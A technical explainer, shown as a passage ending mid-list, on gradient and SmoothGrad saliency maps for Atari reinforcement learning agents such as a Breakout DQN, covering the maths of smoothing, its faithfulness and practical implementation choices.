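# SmoothGrad saliency maps for game-playing reinforcement learning agents, and what smoothing does to their faithfulness

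## What a gradient saliency map of an agent shows, and why it looks noisy

A saliency map is an image that shows how much each pixel of a neural network's input affects a chosen output. Researchers studying agents that learn to play video games from the screen lay the map over a game frame, and bright areas mark the pixels to which the agent's output is most sensitive. The simplest maps use the gradient, which is the derivative of the output with respect to every pixel. They tend to look grainy, with bright specks in parts of the screen where nothing is happening. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method of the same name to reduce this graininess, which adds fresh Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps. The averaged map is usually cleaner, but it may describe the network less accurately, and a viewer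 cannot tell from the picture alone whether it does.

### The agent and its outputs

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives rewards and learns to collect more of them. A deep reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions with a neural network. The running example is an agent for Breakout, the Atari 2600 game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

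The design goes back to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), in which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues named it the deep Q-network, or DQN. Their program turns each 210×160 colour frame grey, shrinks it to 110×84 pixels and crops it to an 84×84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The last four processed frames form one input, the frame stack, which holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, and a fully connected layer reduce those numbers to one output per action. Breakout has four actions: do nothing, launch the ball, move left and move right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses much the same network as its Atari example, with three convolutional layers instead of the original two and pixel values that run from 0 to 1.

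The agent receives a stack of four frames because a single frame shows where the ball is but not where it is going. The Breakout agent in *Pixel to policy* (2023) was poor at detecting the ball's direction when it received one frame at a time, and improved with stacking. Stacking complicates the saliency map, because the gradient contains a value for every pixel of all four frames. One decision therefore yields four maps, and a moving ball is in a different place in each.

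The four outputs are Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the future reward if it takes that action now and then continues to play, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The Breakout agent's policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value, except for some random moves that help it explore. The state value is the future reward expected from a state when the agent follows its policy. The advantage of an action is its Q-value minus the state value, so it measures how much better or worse that action is than following the policy.

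Since a Q-value is the state value plus an advantage, its gradient is the sum of their two gradients, and a pixel can raise all four Q-values together without favouring any action. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) report in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that, for an agent trained on the submarine game Seaquest, the average state value was about 15, while the Q-values of the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average. Large values need not have large gradients, so these figures don't show how much of a Q-value map comes from the state value. But they make it risky to read the map as an explanation of why the agent went left rather than right.

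Some agents, such as actor-critic agents, have no Q-values. An actor-critic agent has an actor, which outputs a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates the state value. Saliency maps of the actor and the critic can look quite different on the same frame.

### The raw gradient map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described the raw gradient map for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They started with a simple model in which a class score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is more complicated, but a weighted sum approximates its score near any particular image. The weights in that approximation are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes all of them. To make the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute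 value of each derivative, and for colour images they kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel.

For the Breakout agent, the Q-value of the chosen action replaces the class score, and the map's value at pixel x is |∂Q(s, a)/∂x|, where s is the frame stack and a is the action. If the derivative at a pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.005. A high value in the map means that a small change to that pixel has a large effect on the Q-value.

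A gradient measures only the effect of small changes to the image. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a feature can have a strong effect overall but a derivative close to zero at the current image, because it saturates the network's output. For example, an agent might respond strongly if the ball were removed but hardly at all if it were dimmed slightly, and a raw gradient map would reflect only the response to dimming.

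Simonyan and colleagues had evidence that their maps carry information. They used them to outline objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, with a network trained on class labels but not object positions. Their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the task. So the bright pixels tend to lie on or near the object, which is plausible for a photograph. But a game frame contains several objects, and we usually want to find out which of them the agent uses.

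Wang and colleagues applied the method to Atari agents. Their dueling network splits near its end into two streams, which estimate the state value and the advantages, and then combines them into Q-values. To see the effect of this split, they computed the absolute gradient of each stream with respect to the input frames, using the advantage of the best action for the second stream. They put the map in the red channel of an image and the grey game frame in the green and blue channels. On the driving game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score display and the road near the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was mostly dark when the road was empty and lit up when a car was directly ahead.

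This pattern is sensible and fits the distinction between state value and advantage, but it comes from two moments of one game. Wang and colleagues did not move a car or cover the score to see whether the outputs changed as the maps implied, and later users did not run such tests either. *Robust Dual View Deep Agent* (2018) applied the recipe to agents in a shooting game, found highlights around the monster, and took this as a sign that the network had learned reasonably. In *Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, Sundar (2018) computed the gradient of the chosen action's Q-value for a Ms. Pac-Man agent and listed as a drawback that the gradient is purely local. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* that gradient maps had by then been the main visual tool for deep reinforcement learning agents, though they thought the maps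 generally poor.

### Why the map looks noisy

People use "noise" to mean the scatter of bright pixels across a saliency map and the way that scatter shifts when the frame changes imperceptibly. The word is slightly misleading because the computation is deterministic, so the same network and frame stack always give the same map.

Much of this comes from the ReLU, the function max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Most Atari networks apply it after every layer but the last. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off units corresponds to a region of the input space. Within a region, the network multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed constants, so it is exactly linear, f(x) = Wx + b, and its gradient is W everywhere. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan,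 Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) describes agents' policies this way. When the input crosses into another region, at least one unit switches and the gradient jumps to a new value, although the output does not jump.

A toy case with one pixel and two ReLU units shows the effect:

f(x) = 2·max(0, x − 0.50) − 3·max(0, x − 0.51)

The output's slope is 0 while the pixel's brightness x is below 0.50, 2 between 0.50 and 0.51, and −1 above that. As x rises from 0.49 to 0.52, the output stays within 0.02 of zero, but a map of absolute derivatives would show the pixel as black, then bright, then half as bright.

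How often a real agent crosses such boundaries depends on the size of its network. Cohan and colleagues trained policies with 32 to 192 ReLU units on four simulated movement tasks and counted the boundaries along the agents' paths. The density of boundaries grew roughly in proportion to the number of units, and training raised it only moderately. The three-layer Atari network described above has 21,632 ReLU units, over a hundred times as many as the largest of these policies. The relationship may not hold for a convolutional network that works on pixels, but the Breakout agent's gradient very likely changes whenever the frame visibly changes.

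Smilkov and colleagues looked at the jumps directly in an image classifier. They chose one pixel in a photograph and moved the whole image in small steps towards a copy with faint Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.01). The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. But the derivatives at the chosen pixel varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image.

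In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) link gradient jumps between nearby inputs to grain within a single map. They argue that, for images, where neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, sharp changes in a network's function appear as fine-grained variation across the pixels of its gradient. To test this, they trained networks that were identical except for the ReLU, which they replaced with rounded versions of varying sharpness. They used four image datasets (two of them the same photographs at different sizes), with ten random starts each. Networks with sharper activation functions had grainier raw gradient maps. On one set of photographs, a measure of average spatial frequency was 0.390 for ordinary ReLU networks and 0.202 for a strongly rounded version. This is better evidence than the single pixel of 2017 because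 they changed the proposed cause and measured the effect. However, the theory behind the link relies on approximations that the paper itself treats with caution, and the networks were all classifiers. The reason to expect the same of Atari agents is that they also use ReLUs.

None of this shows that the grain is an error. Smilkov and colleagues leaned towards calling the fluctuations essentially meaningless, but granted that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. Mehrpanah and colleagues take the grain as a sign that the network relies on fine detail. An experiment by Sundar gives this second reading some support in agents. She used a gradient to construct a disturbance too faint for a person to see, and adding it to a frame of the road-crossing game Freeway changed the agent's choice from up to down. Small changes spread over many pixels can evidently decide an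 action. But when she tightened the limit on how far any pixel could change, the disturbance remained only on pixels belonging to game objects, which suggests that the objects still affect the agent's choice more than the background does.

### Raw gradient maps of Breakout and Seaquest agents

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, compared raw gradient maps with several alternatives on agents for Breakout and Seaquest. The agents were a dueling DQN with a four-frame stack, a version with memory and an attention mechanism, and two actor-critic agents. They laid each map over the game at 50% opacity, with positive gradients in green and negative ones in red, and in most cases showed only the newest frame of the input. Because an agent's map is a video, they also asked whether highlights were stable, meaning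 visible on most frames rather than only every fourth or fifth.

They found that the raw gradient was very noisy, with the noise often mixed in with the features that mattered, and judged it very poorly suited to debugging an agent. They reported similar results for all the agents and both games.

The maps Rosynski and colleagues show look a little better than their verdict suggests. In Breakout, the dueling agent's map highlighted the part of the wall where the ball was about to break through, after which it would bounce along the top and earn many points. In Seaquest, the player's submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, and one map highlighted the empty oxygen bar just as the agent came up for air. The most readable map came from the critic of an actor-critic agent. This agent had settled at one depth, turning left and right and shooting at whatever came. The map showed strong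 gradients on the fish at that depth and almost none elsewhere, although it sometimes also highlighted empty water on either side of the submarine. The actor's gradients were so small that nothing was visible until Rosynski and colleagues multiplied them by 250. One possible cause is the step that converts an actor's scores into probabilities, since a probability already close to 1 hardly changes when the frame changes slightly.

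So the raw maps contained recognisable information about these agents, but in a form that was hard to use, which is a reason to clean them up. It is unclear how far to trust this verdict, because Rosynski and colleagues judged the maps by eye. They looked for highlights on the things a human player would consider important, so a map that correctly showed an agent relying on something else would have scored badly.

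### Faithfulness and visual clarity

Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the agent's output or behaviour depends on, and visual clarity is how easily a person can read the map. Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth, so they judged SmoothGrad largely by clarity, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This criterion assumes that the network uses the object. If the network relies on the background instead, a map that highlights the object will score well despite being unfaithful.

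Greydanus and colleagues built a test case in which judging a saliency map by its appearance could fail. They added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, encoding the move an expert agent would most likely make, and trained new agents to predict that move from the frames. If a Breakout agent learned to read the hints and ignore the game, a map with crisp spots only on the ball and paddle would look right to almost any viewer but would be wrong. A speckled map with its brightest pixels in the top row would be more accurate.

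A raw gradient map is faithful by construction in one sense, because it gives the true derivative of the agent's output at a given frame. But that derivative only describes the effect of very small changes to the pixels. Whether the agent is following the ball depends on how its output would change if the ball were somewhere else. That is a much larger change, and the derivative at a single frame may predict its effect poorly.

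## Why averaging gradients over noisy copies removes noise

Smilkov and colleagues define the SmoothGrad map as

M̂(x) = (1/n) · [∇f(x + ε₁) + ∇f(x + ε₂) + … + ∇f(x + εₙ)]

Here x is the input, f is the target output (the single number whose gradient the map shows), and ∇f is the list of its derivatives with respect to every pixel. For the Breakout agent, x is the frame stack and f(x) is the Q-value of one fixed action. Each ε is a fresh set of random numbers, one for each of the 28,224 pixel values in the stack, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise scale σ is a fraction of the range of pixel values, so if pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), σ = 0.1 typically brightens or darkens each one by about a tenth of the full range. The sample count n is the number of noisy copies.

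Smilkov and colleagues justified averaging with a conjecture that if the derivatives vary sharply between images that look identical, the derivative at any one image is less meaningful than a local average. They supported this with pictures but did not work out what quantity the average represents. Later papers derived that quantity exactly.

### From averaged gradients to a blurred function

As n grows, the average of the n gradients settles on its expected value, E[∇f(x + ε)], where E stands for the average over all possible noise. The next step swaps the order of two operations. The average of the derivatives equals the derivative of the average, so

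E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇f_σ(x), where f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

The function f_σ is a blurred version of the agent's output, whose value at a frame is the average Q-value over all noisy versions of that frame. The gradient and the average can be swapped even for a ReLU network, which has no derivative at the boundaries between its linear regions, because Gaussian noise lands exactly on a boundary with probability zero and the slopes on either side are finite.

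*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for neural networks in general, the SmoothGrad map of a function f is the raw gradient map of f convolved with a Gaussian. (Convolution replaces a function's value at each point with a weighted average of the values around it.) So with enough samples, SmoothGrad accurately gives the gradient of a blurred version of the agent, rather than of the agent itself.

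A second formula for the same map contains no derivatives of f at all. To get it, write the average as an integral over all possible inputs y:

f_σ(x) = ∫ f(y) · p(y − x) dy

where p is the Gaussian density of the noise. Now x appears only inside p. The derivative of p(y − x) with respect to x is p(y − x) · (y − x)/σ², and y − x is just the noise ε, which gives

∇f_σ(x) = E[ε · f(x + ε)] / σ²

This is Stein's lemma, and it means that a pixel's score measures how the Q-value varies with the noise at that pixel. The score is positive if the Q-value tends to be higher in the copies where the noise brightens the pixel, and zero if the Q-value is unrelated to the noise there. If we fit a straight line to the Q-value as a function of the noise at that pixel, using all the noisy copies, its slope is the score. The first formula gives the same number by averaging many local slopes.

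*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) recommends the second formula for functions whose gradient is unavailable, or whose jumps in value make averaging gradients fail. For a neural network, the first formula is usually much better because it needs far fewer samples. For example, if the network ignores a pixel, every gradient there is exactly zero, so averaging gradients gives zero even with one copy. If the Q-value is about 15 and σ = 0.1, the second formula gives that pixel a single-copy score that varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 15/0.1 = 150.

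### A ripple on a slope

A function of one pixel shows what blurring does to a gradient:

f(x) = 2x + 0.1 · sin(50x)

The output rises by about 2 as the pixel goes from black to white, with a ripple that never shifts it by more than 0.1. The derivative is 2 + 5 · cos(50x), which swings between −3 and 7 and equals 7 at x = 0. Differentiating multiplies the ripple's height of 0.1 by its frequency of 50, so a ripple that is tiny in the output dominates the derivative.

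Suppose the gradient is 2 + 5 cos(50x), and we average it over copies of the input x = 0 with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The 2 is the same in every copy. The cosine is positive in some copies and negative in others, and its average is exp(−50²σ²/2). The smoothed gradient at x = 0 is therefore 2 + 5 · exp(−50²σ²/2).

| Noise scale σ | Share of the ripple's slope that remains | Smoothed gradient | Spread of the gradient from one copy | Typical sampling error at n = 50 |
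|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw gradient) | 100% | 7.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 88% | 6.41 | 0.78 | 0.11 |
| 0.05 | 4.4% | 2.22 | 3.53 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | under 0.001% | 2.00 | 3.54 | 0.50 |

The ripple repeats every 0.126 units of brightness. With σ = 0.01, nearly all the copies stay close to the same crest, so little of the ripple's slope cancels. With σ = 0.1, they cover several crests and troughs, so the ripple's slopes average out and leave only the overall slope of 2.

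The cancellation depends on keeping the signs, so the absolute value has to come after the average. If we took the absolute value of each copy's derivative first, the result at σ = 0.1 would be 3.44 instead of 2.00, so the ripple would still add 1.44 to the slope.

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) extends this reasoning to other functions by treating them as sums of waves. Taking a gradient amplifies each wave in proportion to its frequency, while averaging over Gaussian noise damps the fastest waves most. Together they favour a middle band of frequencies, whose position depends on σ. SmoothGrad therefore removes only the fluctuations with frequencies well above this band. In the one-pixel case the favoured frequency is 1/σ, so σ = 0.1 removes nearly all of the slope of a ripple of frequency 50 but leaves 61% of the slope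 of a ripple of frequency 10.

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour apply the same explanation to a variant that averages squared gradients, but the ripple example does not support it there. Squared derivatives are never negative, so they cannot cancel. At σ = 0.1 their average is 16.5, whereas the slope of 2 alone would give 4.

### Smoothing a network made of linear pieces

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Its smoothed gradient is therefore an average of the regions' gradients, weighted by the probability that a noisy copy of the input x lands in each region. These probabilities change gradually as x moves, so the smoothed gradient does too.

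For example, the earlier toy function has boundaries at 0.50 and 0.51, and its raw derivatives at brightness 0.490, 0.505 and 0.520 are 0, 2 and −1. With σ = 0.1 the smoothed derivatives are −0.34, −0.40 and −0.46, so three frames that look the same to a person get nearly the same score. The result at 0.490 also shows that smoothing can brighten a pixel that was black in the raw map, because some noisy copies switch on units that are off at the clean frame.

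Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues prove a general limit on such changes. If the output never exceeds F in size, the smoothed gradient can change by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance between inputs, so doubling σ cuts the limit to a quarter. The theorem covers an actor's probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, but it does not directly cover a DQN, because Q-values have no fixed maximum over all conceivable inputs. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues also tested image classifiers against attacks that slightly alter an image to change the map but not the predicted class. On most of their measures, the smoothed maps were more robust than the raw ones.

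An earlier theoretical paper came to a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, expanded the SmoothGrad average as a Taylor series. For one pixel, it begins

smoothed gradient = f′ + (σ²/2) · f‴ + (σ⁴/8) · f⁽⁵⁾ + …

where f‴ and f⁽⁵⁾ are the third and fifth derivatives of f. The terms with odd powers of the noise drop out, since positive and negative noise are equally likely. Seo and colleagues found no term in this series that corresponds to smoothing, and concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth. They suggested that it works by bringing in higher-order derivatives, which might have some connection to good explanations.

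The extra terms account for the smoothing. In the ripple example at σ = 0.01, the series runs 7 − 0.625 + 0.039 − … and converges to 6.41, the same value as before. The correction is negative because the derivative is at a peak, which averaging lowers. The series is of little practical use at larger noise scales. At σ = 0.1, its terms grow to about 150,000 before they shrink and cancel, so the first few don't give a useful estimate of the total.

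The problem is worse for ReLU networks. Inside a linear region, the second and higher derivatives are zero, so every correction term vanishes and the series predicts that SmoothGrad changes nothing. For the toy function at 0.490, it gives 0 for every σ, but the true value at σ = 0.1 is −0.34. All of the change comes from crossing region boundaries, which the series leaves out. Seo and colleagues assumed that the function is smooth everywhere the noise reaches. They conceded in a footnote that most modern networks are only piecewise smooth, but replied that networks can approximate smooth functions closely. This doesn't justify the assumption, because two functions can have nearly equal values and very different derivatives. For example, the rippled function is never more than 0.1 away from 2x, but its slope at zero is 7 instead of 2.

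They also assumed a final squashing step such as the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. This step adds some curvature, so the higher derivatives of a classifier's probabilities can be nonzero. A DQN's Q-values usually come straight from a linear layer, so the blurred-function account is the one to rely on for the Breakout agent.

### Sampling error and shift

A SmoothGrad map can differ from the raw map for two unrelated reasons. Averaging over n noisy copies only estimates the average over all possible noise, so the map contains sampling error. SmoothGrad also estimates the gradient of the smoothed function f_σ rather than the gradient of f.

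*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2024) separates the two most clearly. It treats SmoothGrad as Monte Carlo integration, the estimation of an integral from random samples, and proves that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated runs equals the gradient of the blurred function. It also shows that the estimate's standard deviation is the spread of a single copy's gradient divided by √n. The sampling error is 22% of that spread with 20 copies and 14% with 50, and halving it takes four times as many copies. This rate does not depend on the number of pixels, so random sampling is feasible in a space of 28,224 dimensions, where an exact calculation is not.

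Averaging more copies reduces the sampling error but not the shift. In the ripple example at σ = 0.05, 50 copies give about 2.22 ± 0.50 and 5,000 copies give about 2.22 ± 0.05, while the raw gradient is 7. *AdaptGrad* (2024) also notes that σ determines the value the average converges to. Computing the map twice with different random noise and comparing the results shows how large the sampling error is. The comparison cannot reveal the shift, which is the same in both maps, so two nearly identical maps may both be far from the raw gradient. Whether that distance counts as an error depends on whether the blurred function is the right thing to explain, which the mathematics does not determine.

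*Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) derives an upper limit on the distance between the smoothed and raw maps that is proportional to σ√m, where m is the number of input values. The noise also moves the input by roughly σ√m. For the Breakout agent √m is 168, so with σ = 0.1 nearly every noisy copy lies at a distance of about 17 from the clean frame stack, because noise that is faint at each pixel adds up over the whole stack. Moving the ball changes only a few pixels in each frame. If the ball covers two pixels, moving it in all four frames amounts to a distance of at most 4.

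The limit cannot hold for ReLU networks without further conditions. Right beside a boundary, even the smallest noise puts about half of the copies on the other side, so the averaged gradient falls about halfway between the values on the two sides. The measurements by Ye and Farnia therefore matter more than the formula. They trained classifiers on the standard image collections CIFAR10 and ImageNet and found that the distance between the smoothed and raw maps rose steadily with σ on both.

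In the same experiments, they trained pairs of networks on separate halves of the data and compared the two networks' maps of the same image. For ImageNet, smoothing with σ = 0.15 and 100 copies raised the overlap between the 500 brightest pixels of each map from 0.061 to 0.122, which is still low. Smoothing therefore seems to remove some detail peculiar to one network. This helps someone who wants to know what is generally useful for recognising an object, but it may remove the detail that someone debugging a particular agent needs to see.

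In Zhou and colleagues' theory, the noise need not be Gaussian, because other bell-like or flat distributions also blur the function. Their formal definition requires a distribution that is exactly zero outside some finite range, and they count the Gaussian as meeting it, although it does not. This error is harmless for ReLU networks, since the Gaussian's tails shrink much faster than the network's output can grow. They also compared five distributions on three pretrained classifiers, measuring the share of the saliency map's five brightest pixels that fell inside a box around the labelled object. The shape of the noise made little difference, with scores averaged over the classifiers ranging only from 0.675 to 0.704, the Gaussian's being the highest.

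Compared with the raw maps, Gaussian smoothing raised the score on MobileNet from 0.572 to 0.664, but lowered it slightly on VGG16, from 0.709 to 0.699, and on Inception, from 0.761 to 0.749. Evidently, a cleaner map doesn't always have its brightest pixels in better places. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 0.6405 for the raw maps, which matches the average of VGG16 and MobileNet alone. The average over all three networks is 0.681, so the overall advantage of smoothing is smaller than their summary suggests. The score also doesn't measure faithfulness, because it assumes that the network relies on the labelled object.

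### Averaging over brightness, not across the screen

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's score across noisy copies of the same frame. It never mixes the scores of different pixels, unlike a Gaussian blur filter, which replaces each pixel of a map with a weighted average of its neighbours. The convolution takes place in a space where each axis is the brightness of one pixel, so "nearby" describes frames with similar brightness at every pixel, not pixels that are close together on the screen.

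If the network were exactly linear, its gradient would be the same for every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad would return the raw map unchanged, however grainy it was. A blur filter would smear that map. It would also light up a pixel that the network ignores if the network relied on the pixel next to it, whereas SmoothGrad would leave the ignored pixel black. This difference matters for game frames, where a ball may be only a pixel or two wide and a blur filter would make it impossible to tell the ball's own score from that of the empty space around it.

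The best available explanation for why a SmoothGrad map looks less grainy across the screen comes from Mehrpanah and colleagues' work on the complexity-faithfulness trade-off, which links sharp changes in a network's function to fine grain in its gradient map. Averaging over noisy copies blurs the function and removes its sharp changes, so the grain should fade too, even though SmoothGrad does not average neighbouring pixels together. The link concerns only the finest grain and does not predict what happens to the broader patterns in a map.

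Smilkov and colleagues were open to other explanations. They found that smoothing helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, and suggested that noise might affect different textures differently. Breakout's maps might benefit more than most because its background is plain black, but the observation came from photographs. Separately, they proposed for future work penalising a network during training for large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels. Unlike SmoothGrad, this would act directly on the spatial pattern.

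## Computing a smoothed map for an agent

A SmoothGrad map takes only a few lines of code, but several choices in those lines change what the map means. For one decision of the agent, the procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the target output and fix the action it refers to.
2. Scale the frame stack as the network expects, and make n noisy copies of it.
3. Compute the gradient of the target output for each copy.
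4. Average the gradients, keeping their signs.
5. Turn the average into an image for each frame, with one brightness scale for the whole video.

In pseudocode, for a DQN:

```
x = frame stack, pixels scaled to 0–1          # 4 × 84 × 84
a = action with the highest Q-value at x       # fixed from here on
total = 0;  total_sq = 0                       # same shape as x
repeat n times:
    e = Gaussian noise, mean 0, std σ          # same shape as x
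    q = Q(x + e)
    t = q[a] − mean of q over the other actions
    g = gradient of t with respect to the noisy input
    total = total + g;  total_sq = total_sq + g²
mean = total / n                               # SmoothGrad
variance = total_sq / n − mean²                # VarGrad (optional)
image = |mean| / one constant for the whole video
```

### Choosing the target output

The gradient of the chosen action's Q-value, the obvious target for a DQN, mostly reflects how good the state is. Suppose the Breakout agent's Q-values are 10.2 for moving left, 10.1 for doing nothing, 10.1 for launching the ball and 10.0 for moving right, so it moves left. In a worse state, with a ball lost, they are 5.2, 5.1, 5.1 and 5.0. The Q-value of moving left has dropped by 5, but its lead over the other actions is the same. The changes in that Q-value along a path from the first frame stack to the second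 must add up to −5, and all of that total reflects the value of the state. At any single frame, the proportions due to state value and to the action's lead can differ, but pixels that distinguish good states from bad ones will often have the largest derivatives.

Two invented pixels illustrate how this changes a map. The "difference" in the last column is the Q-value of moving left minus the mean Q-value of the other three actions.

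| Input | Left | Nothing | Launch | Right | Derivative of Q(left) | Derivative of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean frame | 10.20 | 10.10 | 10.10 | 10.00 | – | – |
| Brick pixel brighter by 0.1 | 10.70 | 10.60 | 10.60 | 10.50 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Ball pixel brighter by 0.1 | 10.25 | 10.10 | 10.10 | 9.95 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

In a map of Q(left), the brick pixel is ten times as bright as the ball pixel, but it raises all four Q-values equally, so it doesn't affect the choice of action. If the derivatives stay the same, darkening the ball pixel by a little more than 0.2 would give another action a higher Q-value than left. The difference between Q(left) and the mean of the other three Q-values is therefore a better target for explaining the choice. Subtracting the mean of all four Q-values gives the same map at three-quarters of the brightness. Subtracting the highest Q-value doesn't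 work, because that is the chosen action's own Q-value and the result is always zero. To explain why the agent chose left over right specifically, we can use Q(left) − Q(right).

Smilkov and colleagues compared two classes by scaling each class's map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracting one map from the other. With Q-values, subtracting the outputs before taking the gradient is better, because Q-values share a unit and need no scaling. Subtracting maps of absolute values can also hide important pixels. The ball pixel above has a derivative of 0.5 for left and −0.5 for right, so subtracting the absolute maps would give 0 there, whereas the derivative of Q(left) − Q(right) is 1.

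Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found that this distinction matters for real agents. They trained DQNs on four games and compared maps made by altering parts of the frame, without gradients. They tested how well each map found pixels that affect the Q-value and, separately, pixels that affect the advantage. No method did well on both. None of the maps they inspected from SARFA, a method that looks for changes specific to the chosen action, marked the game score as relevant, while maps from the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how well the game is going but has little bearing on where to move the paddle.

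Whatever the target, the action must stay fixed across the noisy copies. If the code picks the best action again for each copy, the resulting map no longer explains the move the agent made. The code then computes the gradient of the highest Q-value, which is the state value of an agent that always takes the best action.

For an actor, a common target is the log-probability of the chosen action. If zₐ is the actor's score for action a before the softmax and p is the probability of that action, then

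∇ log p = (1 − p) · (∇zₐ − weighted mean of the other actions' ∇z)

where the weights are the other actions' relative probabilities. This target already compares the chosen action with the alternatives, so anything that raises all the scores equally drops out. But the factor 1 − p makes the gradient tiny when the agent is confident. At p = 0.99 it is 0.01, and taking the gradient of the probability itself gives almost the same factor. The factor also affects the average over noisy copies. A copy in which p has fallen to 0.1 counts with a factor of 0.9, so a few copies in which the agent would probably have acted differently can dominate the map.

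The difference between zₐ and the mean of the other scores avoids this factor. Greydanus and colleagues also found that pre-softmax scores gave sharper maps than probabilities, although they made their maps by blurring parts of the frame. A single score is a poor target because adding the same amount to every score changes it but leaves the policy unchanged.

The state value is the right target for showing why the agent rates a situation as good or bad. It comes from the critic of an actor-critic agent or the value stream of a dueling network. In raw gradient maps of a dueling agent playing Seaquest, Rosynski and colleagues saw more gradient on the submarine in the advantage stream and more on the oxygen bar in the value stream, though both maps were very noisy. Mapping the streams separately also helped them debug another agent, which was scoring over 3,000 points despite faults in its network.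 With guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, the value stream's map was strong but chaotic. This led them to a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the two streams.

A hidden layer is useful for comparing agents whose outputs differ. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared DQNs with actor-critic agents on Atari games by computing SmoothGrad maps for the last hidden layer, which had 512 units in every network. The gradient of this layer is a set of 512 maps, which have to be combined into one. Adding them up takes a single backward pass, but it gives a unit that has no effect on the output layer as much weight as one that determines the action. Their SmoothGrad formula has no weights to correct for this, although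 the formula for their main method, LRP, does. Changing the output layer's weights would therefore not change the SmoothGrad map, even if it reversed every action. I would weight each unit by its effect on the chosen action, or compute the map for the output itself.

 

### Adding noise to the frame stack

The standard deviation that a given σ represents depends on how the code scales the pixels. If σ is a fraction of the pixel range, σ = 0.1 means a standard deviation of 0.1 for pixels from 0 to 1 and 25.5 for pixels from 0 to 255. Captum, a library of explanation methods for PyTorch, instead takes the standard deviation in raw input units, with a default of 1.0. For pixels from 0 to 1, this default equals the whole range and the noise hides the frame, while for pixels from 0 to 255 it is 0.4% of the range.

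MONAI, a library for medical imaging, sets σ to a fraction of the difference between the brightest and darkest values in the current input. In a game, σ would then change whenever the brightest object appears or disappears, so for a video it is safer to use a fraction of the full range of possible pixel values. The noise should also be added after preprocessing, because shrinking a frame averages neighbouring pixels and weakens noise added earlier.

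Noise pushes some pixels below black or above white. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) clips the noisy copies to the valid range, while Captum does not. Clipping avoids brightness values that the agent has never received. But most of a Breakout frame is black, and at each black pixel clipping removes the noise from about half of the copies, which brightens the background by 0.04 on average at σ = 0.1. The averaged gradient is then no longer the gradient of the Gaussian-blurred function described earlier. Without clipping, the mathematics is exact, but the network receives negative brightness values. Either choice is defensible, but maps made with clipping are not directly comparable to maps made without it.

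A stack of four frames also requires choosing whether to draw separate noise for each frame or use the same noise in all of them. Captum draws separate noise for every input value. At σ = 0.1, the difference between two successive frames at an empty pixel then has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the background flickers as if small objects were appearing and vanishing. An agent that detects the ball's direction by comparing frames may respond to this flicker, and the map will include that response.

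Shared noise adds the same random pattern to all four frames. If there is no clipping, subtracting one frame from the next cancels the noise, so the ball's apparent motion is intact. But shared noise smooths the agent's output only along changes that affect all four frames equally. If the gradient fluctuates sharply when one frame changes relative to another, that fluctuation may remain in the map. Separate noise is the standard method and the better default for comparison with other work. Shared noise is worth trying to test whether the agent uses motion. A large disagreement between the two maps suggests that the flicker separate noise creates between frames affects the result.

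### Averaging the gradients

There are four common ways to combine the gradients g from the noisy copies:

- the absolute value of the mean, |mean(g)|;
- the mean of the absolute values, mean(|g|);
- the mean of the squares, mean(g²);
- the variance, mean(g²) − mean(g)², known as VarGrad.

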